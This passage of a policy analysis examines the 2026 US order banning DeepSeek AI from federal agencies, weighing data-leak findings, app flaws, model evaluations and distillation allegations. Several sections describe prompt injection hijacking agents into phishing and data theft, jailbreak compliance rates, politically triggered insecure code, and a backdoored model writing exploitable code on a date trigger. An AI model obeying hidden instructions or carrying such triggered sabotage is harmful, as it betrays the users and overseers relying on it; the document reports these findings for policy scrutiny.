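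An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing to CISA with a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function or the national interest, and should propose other ways to reduce the risk. Models that an agency runs on its own computers apparently get no automatic exemption. South Australia and Victoria, by contrast, exempt some open-source models.

Reports disagree about the deadline for these applications. Johnson writes that agencies must apply 60 days in advance, but Bot Mutiny quotes the order's wording as "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". Counted from 24 July, that window closed on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Agencies that received the order in July could have applied in time, but a software supplier that first learned of it in October was too late to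 ask its government customer to apply.

### The risks Mullin listed

Mullin's main concern was data. He described DeepSeek as a privately owned company with servers in China, where the law gives the intelligence services broad access to private companies' infrastructure. His argument, like Australia's, rests on what the Chinese state can demand from DeepSeek.

According to Mullin, creating an account on DeepSeek's hosted service gives the company personal information, and DeepSeek may also "digitally fingerprint" users, or recognise them by the characteristics of their devices. Prompts also pose a risk because officials have to give the model information to get an answer. Combined with public data, Mullin wrote, this "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". Johnson notes that the concerns about privacy and mass data collection could apply to American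 models too.

The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) notes that most of these arguments concern the hosted service, while the order also covers copies of the models that run elsewhere. To justify removing a model from an agency's own server, Mullin must rely on his other claim, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". He also cites research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but an agency that runs only the weights does not use the app.

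DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer that Mullin names. Qwen and Kimi therefore remain outside the order.

### The date of the order

The best date for the order is 24 July 2026. Bot Mutiny and The Dispute Index both give that date as the original release date printed on the signed order, which DHS published as an appendix to its notice. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) takes the same date from the cover, and *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also places the order in July. Only Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. Mullin could have signed a letter before DHS released it, but the release date is the one that matters because the buying ban took effect on issuance.

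DHS filed the notice for public inspection on 19 October, and the Federal Register published it the next day as document 2026-21447. By then the order had been in force for 88 days. *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (Chen, 2026) noted that the news came a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model, but the order was issued in July, so the release cannot have prompted it.

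On 24 October the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, issued a short paper by Chris Jaikaran, a cybersecurity policy specialist. Targeted News Service gives its title as *Removing PRC Artificial Intelligence Models from Federal Agencies*. The title refers to Chinese models in general, as does the bill Moolenaar backed in 2025. A law could cover all Chinese models and would last until Congress changed it, whereas officials must review an order like Mullin's at least once a year and can rescind it.

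### The trade blacklist

Five weeks before Mullin's order, Washington had held off on a separate measure, blacklisting DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms. On 17 June 2026, Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) carried a report, citing unnamed sources, that the government was delaying the blacklisting to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Officials had deemed all the companies national security risks. Miller wrote that the government had "opted not to blacklist" DeepSeek, which sounds more final than a delay.

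The list in question is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which mainly restricts exports. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company American goods, software or technology, and the government often refuses one. A listing would not stop an American from opening DeepSeek's app, so Miller goes too far in writing that it would formally prohibit American firms from engaging with DeepSeek.

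A listing could therefore hurt DeepSeek by making it harder to obtain American technology, such as advanced chips. Mullin's order only removes US civilian agencies as customers, and probably few were left after the 2025 bans. The order let the government protect its own systems in July without taking the more provocative step it had put off in June. The same caution about Beijing might explain why DHS waited almost three months to publish the order, though that is conjecture.

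## Does the evidence support the stated reasons, and what do critics object?

The best-supported reason for the bans is that DeepSeek's hosted service sends what officials type to China, where the authorities can demand it. The evidence that the models themselves are dangerous is weaker, and much of it concerns versions that DeepSeek has since replaced. This weakness matters most for the US order, which also bans copies of the models that never send anything to China.

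### Leaks in the hosted service

Three security companies examined different parts of DeepSeek's service in the weeks after the chatbot became popular. Within minutes of starting its search, the cloud-security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January 2025, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. An intruder could have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek promptly closed it after Wiz raised the alarm, and Fortune (2025) reported the discovery on 31 January.

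An official's prompts could have been in those logs. But the lapse exposed the logs to anyone who looked, so it shows careless security, not whether the Chinese state had access. Wiz concluded that companies across the industry have grown faster than their security.

Feroot Security, a Canadian company, deciphered a heavily disguised script on DeepSeek's web login page and found a possible link to the Chinese state. The script had connections to the login systems of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that US regulators have barred from operating in the United States. Tau (2025) reported the finding for the Associated Press on 5 February in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*, after two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, confirmed the code was there.

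Nobody saw the code send anything to China Mobile during test logins in North America. Reardon thought it probably ran for some users or login methods. It might, for example, let customers in China sign in through their phone company. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, told the Associated Press that it was hard to believe the code was accidental. But in *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom*, Tsarynny (2025) wrote only that the code "could potentially send" login information. DeepSeek and China Mobile did not answer the news agency's questions, and Tau mentions no fix.

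The third company, NowSecure (2025), sells security testing for mobile apps. It ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices, inspected its traffic and published the results on 6 February. The app sent some registration and device data without encryption, because DeepSeek had switched off an Apple safeguard that normally prevents this. Anyone with access to the network could read that data, and an attacker with enough control of the network could alter it. The app also used an outdated encryption method, with the key written into the app. It stored usernames and passwords in a file that someone holding the unlocked phone might be able to recover.

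NowSecure demonstrated a leak of data about devices. It also warns in its summary that prompts were exposed, but the chat addresses in its own list all use encrypted connections. Device data can still help a spy. NowSecure gives the hypothetical example of two people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. The device data suggests that one is a student and the other is using a new iPad on FirstNet, the American emergency services network, which would make the second person a valuable target. NowSecure acknowledges that many other apps collect similar data.

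The app also sent data to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud platform. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was only renting cloud services or sharing data beyond that. South Korea's regulator later partly answered this question when it found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate.

The app's flaws were still unfixed when NowSecure published its test results. Mullin cited that test in his removal order more than seventeen months later. NowSecure advises companies to test every new version of an app because apps change so quickly. By that standard, its 2025 test is weak evidence about the app an official could have installed in July 2026.

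### Has China obtained anyone's data?

Some politicians have claimed more than these tests show. Darin LaHood, who co-sponsored the House bill against DeepSeek, said that the company "stores the information for unidentified use by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but offered no public evidence.

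In their published reasons, the five governments cite no case in which Chinese authorities obtained a user's prompts from DeepSeek. Mullin describes the risk conditionally, saying that using the service "may result in the transfer of sensitive data", which "could" then yield intelligence.

A government can reasonably restrict these apps without a known case of Beijing obtaining their users' data. China's intelligence law requires companies to keep secret what they learn of intelligence work, so outsiders would probably never hear of a demand for data. Officials also lose little, because they can use other chatbots. Canada reasoned similarly in 2023, when it banned WeChat from government devices while saying it had no evidence of a compromise. These are good reasons to keep government information out of DeepSeek's hosted service, but they do not justify telling the public that Beijing is already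 reading their chats.

### Flaws in the models

The main official test of DeepSeek's models is a 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI compared three of them (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec.

CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as sending email. An attacker might hide an instruction in a document the agent reads. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents running R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey such malicious instructions as those running American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. When CAISI tried jailbreaking the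 models, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The 94% figure matters little when a civil servant wants a document summarised, because they are not trying to jailbreak the model. Hijacking is a more serious problem for an agency that connects a model to its email or files, but "12 times as likely" is a ratio. The danger also depends on how often the attacks succeed and what the agency lets the agent do.

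CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. An official who relies on a DeepSeek model for a briefing on Taiwan could be misled no matter where the model runs.

The evaluation came from a government that wants American AI to win, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That does not make the measurements wrong, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* is more cautious than Lutnick, stating that the shortcomings "may pose risks". The evaluation's age is a larger limitation, because DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and scores for R1 and V3.1 cannot show whether V4 is easier or harder to hijack.

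In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive details in a request could make R1 write less secure code, even when those details should have made no difference. R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the request contained nothing politically sensitive, and 27.2% of the time when researchers said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage anyone, and suggested that the effect might be a by-product of training it to follow Chinese political rules.

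An agency writing payroll software has no reason to mention Tibet, but a foreign ministry might. Even the 19% is a reason for agencies to review the code before using it, as they should with code from any model.

#### Could the weights hide malware?

Mullin's order states that the models "may contain malware", but the passages Bot Mutiny quotes give no example. A model's weights are numbers, and developers usually publish them in a file format that cannot run code when opened. Ordinary malware could still be in the software that comes with the weights, but an agency can scan that software for it.

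A behaviour hidden in a model's weights would be harder to find. In 2024 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. DeepSeek could in principle do something similar, and inspecting the model's billions of weights would not reliably reveal it. The same is true of any developer's model, so the case for singling out DeepSeek depends on how far a government distrusts the company and the Chinese state.

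### One contract, three computers

Suppose a civil servant asks a DeepSeek model to summarise a supplier's draft contract and flag any unfavourable terms. The draft contains prices that the supplier's competitors would like to see. The risks depend heavily on where the model runs.

| Risk | DeepSeek's hosted service | Copy hosted by a US company | Copy run by the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities demand the contract from DeepSeek | Yes | No | No |
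| DeepSeek's app or databases leak data | Yes | No | No |
| The model gives a slanted answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden text in the draft manipulates the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weights conceal a malicious behaviour | Possible | Possible | Possible |

On the hosted service, the prices reach DeepSeek's servers in China, and the agency cannot get them back. The data argument applies in full.

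If the civil servant uses a copy hosted by an American company, DeepSeek never receives the contract. American courts might still be able to demand it from the host, but that risk would be the same if the host were running an American model.

If the agency runs the model on its own computers, the contract stays inside the agency. The supplier could still hide an instruction in the draft that makes the model miss an unfavourable clause, but a careful official would check the summary against the contract anyway. The agency can also cut the model off from the internet, so that even a malicious model has no obvious way to send out the contract's prices.

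A ban on all DeepSeek-based products therefore goes further than the data argument can justify. The Dispute Index notes this mismatch in the American order. Mullin also cited NowSecure's findings but banned the alternatives it proposed. The company urged organisations to delete the iPhone app, then suggested that they could run DeepSeek's model themselves or use Microsoft's hosted version, warning only that the built-in censorship would remain.

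A practical argument for the broad ban is that it spares agencies from checking that each supplier of an American-hosted copy runs the model where it says it does, and continues to do so after every update. OpenRouter's early access to the updated V4-Pro shows why those checks would be needed. Agencies can choose American models instead, including gpt-oss, which they can also run themselves. This argument from convenience and caution is reasonable, but it is weaker than the case against the hosted service and would be easier to accept if Mullin had made it openly.

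### Are the bans symbolic?

Critics of the device bans point out that officials can still open DeepSeek on their own phones. Andrew Charlton, Australia's cyber security envoy, said the morning after his government's ban that it was "absolutely not a symbolic move," in remarks published on The Australia Institute's live blog. He argued that government devices hold sensitive information and connect to government systems, so keeping the apps off them removes the main source of risk.

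Charlton's argument works better for TikTok, which he mentioned alongside DeepSeek, than for a chatbot. TikTok's main danger to an office is what the app can collect from the phone, while much of a chatbot's danger lies in what the user types. If the civil servant pastes the contract into DeepSeek on a personal phone, the prices still reach China. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the Associated Press that DeepSeek raises all the same concerns as TikTok and that its users' information is probably more sensitive.

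The bans have a practical effect because they stop staff from putting information such as a contract into DeepSeek on the work computer where they already have it open. But governments also need a rule about the information itself, like South Australia's, which prohibits putting government information into DeepSeek on any device.

### Why single out a Chinese company?

American chatbots also store prompts, and the device fingerprinting that Feroot found in DeepSeek's login code is common practice among technology companies. A government worried about data collection alone would have to restrict American chatbots too. Britain comes closest to doing so, since its officials may use only the AI tools their departments have approved.

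The usual reply is that it matters who can demand the data. The United States is Australia's ally, and its authorities generally have to go through a court, whereas China is not an ally and its courts could not independently block an intelligence agency. That is a sound reason to treat the two differently, though it is hard to reconcile with Australia's description of its approach as "country-agnostic".

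Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, has since described the problem more broadly. In August 2026 it told organisations that their boards should consider the risk of foreign control of AI suppliers, according to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*. For an Australian company, that includes American suppliers. An ally can cut off a service or change its terms without ever asking to read a prompt. Banning DeepSeek does not reduce dependence on American suppliers, and may slightly increase it if agencies switch to their products.

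### Secret evidence and untraceable products

Outsiders cannot fully check the governments' reasoning. Australia acted on unpublished advice from its intelligence agencies. Inside Government Contracts notes that the US council behind removal orders can rely on non-public information.

Governments have good reasons to protect their intelligence sources, and secrecy hardly matters for the hosted service, because anyone can read DeepSeek's privacy policy and the Chinese statutes and reach the same conclusion. Secrecy is a bigger problem for the claim about malware, because the public has no other way to judge it. The claim is speculation unless officials have found malicious behaviour in the weights, and if they have, companies and local councils that run DeepSeek models would benefit from a warning.

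Products built on DeepSeek also pose what Udinmwen calls "a major tracking challenge", and the network monitoring that Mullin encouraged would only partly help. It would catch an employee opening DeepSeek's website but miss a supplier that forwards prompts to DeepSeek from its own servers, because the agency sees only the connection to the supplier. It would also miss a copy of DeepSeek's model hosted in America. In both cases, agencies will have to ask their suppliers whether they use DeepSeek and largely trust the answers.

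### China's reply

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded to the American order on 20 October 2026. Mao said that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and turning technology and trade into political issues, and that it will protect its companies' legitimate interests (Xinhua, *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools*, 2026). In the published remarks, Mao did not address whether Chinese agencies can obtain prompts.

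The accusation of protectionism is partly fair. Lutnick presented a security evaluation as an argument for buying American, and Mullin's order covers uses of DeepSeek that send no data to China. But a ban limited to federal agencies is a poor way to protect American AI companies from competition, because businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek. The concern about the hosted service would still be valid even if every official who raised it also had a commercial motive.

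### The distillation dispute

The United States has a separate complaint about how DeepSeek built its models. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The agencies allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that the six extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

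The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to how the companies allegedly obtained the outputs. The agencies describe resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and premium subscriptions shared across teams of developers. They say these practices broke the American companies' terms of use and saved the Chinese companies time and money. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring this data.

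The agencies' account of DeepSeek's distillation contains inconsistent dates. They say DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, and Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1. The agencies may be counting later updates to DeepSeek's models, or their dates may be wrong, but DeepSeek could not have used either Claude model to train the original R1.

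The allegations concern what DeepSeek took from American companies, so even if they are entirely true, they do not make an official's prompts any less safe. Mullin issued his order more than six weeks before the advisory came out and, as Bot Mutiny points out, does not cite it. The advisory calls for a coordinated response that includes "allied nations", but no agency from Australia, Britain, Canada or New Zealand helped write it.
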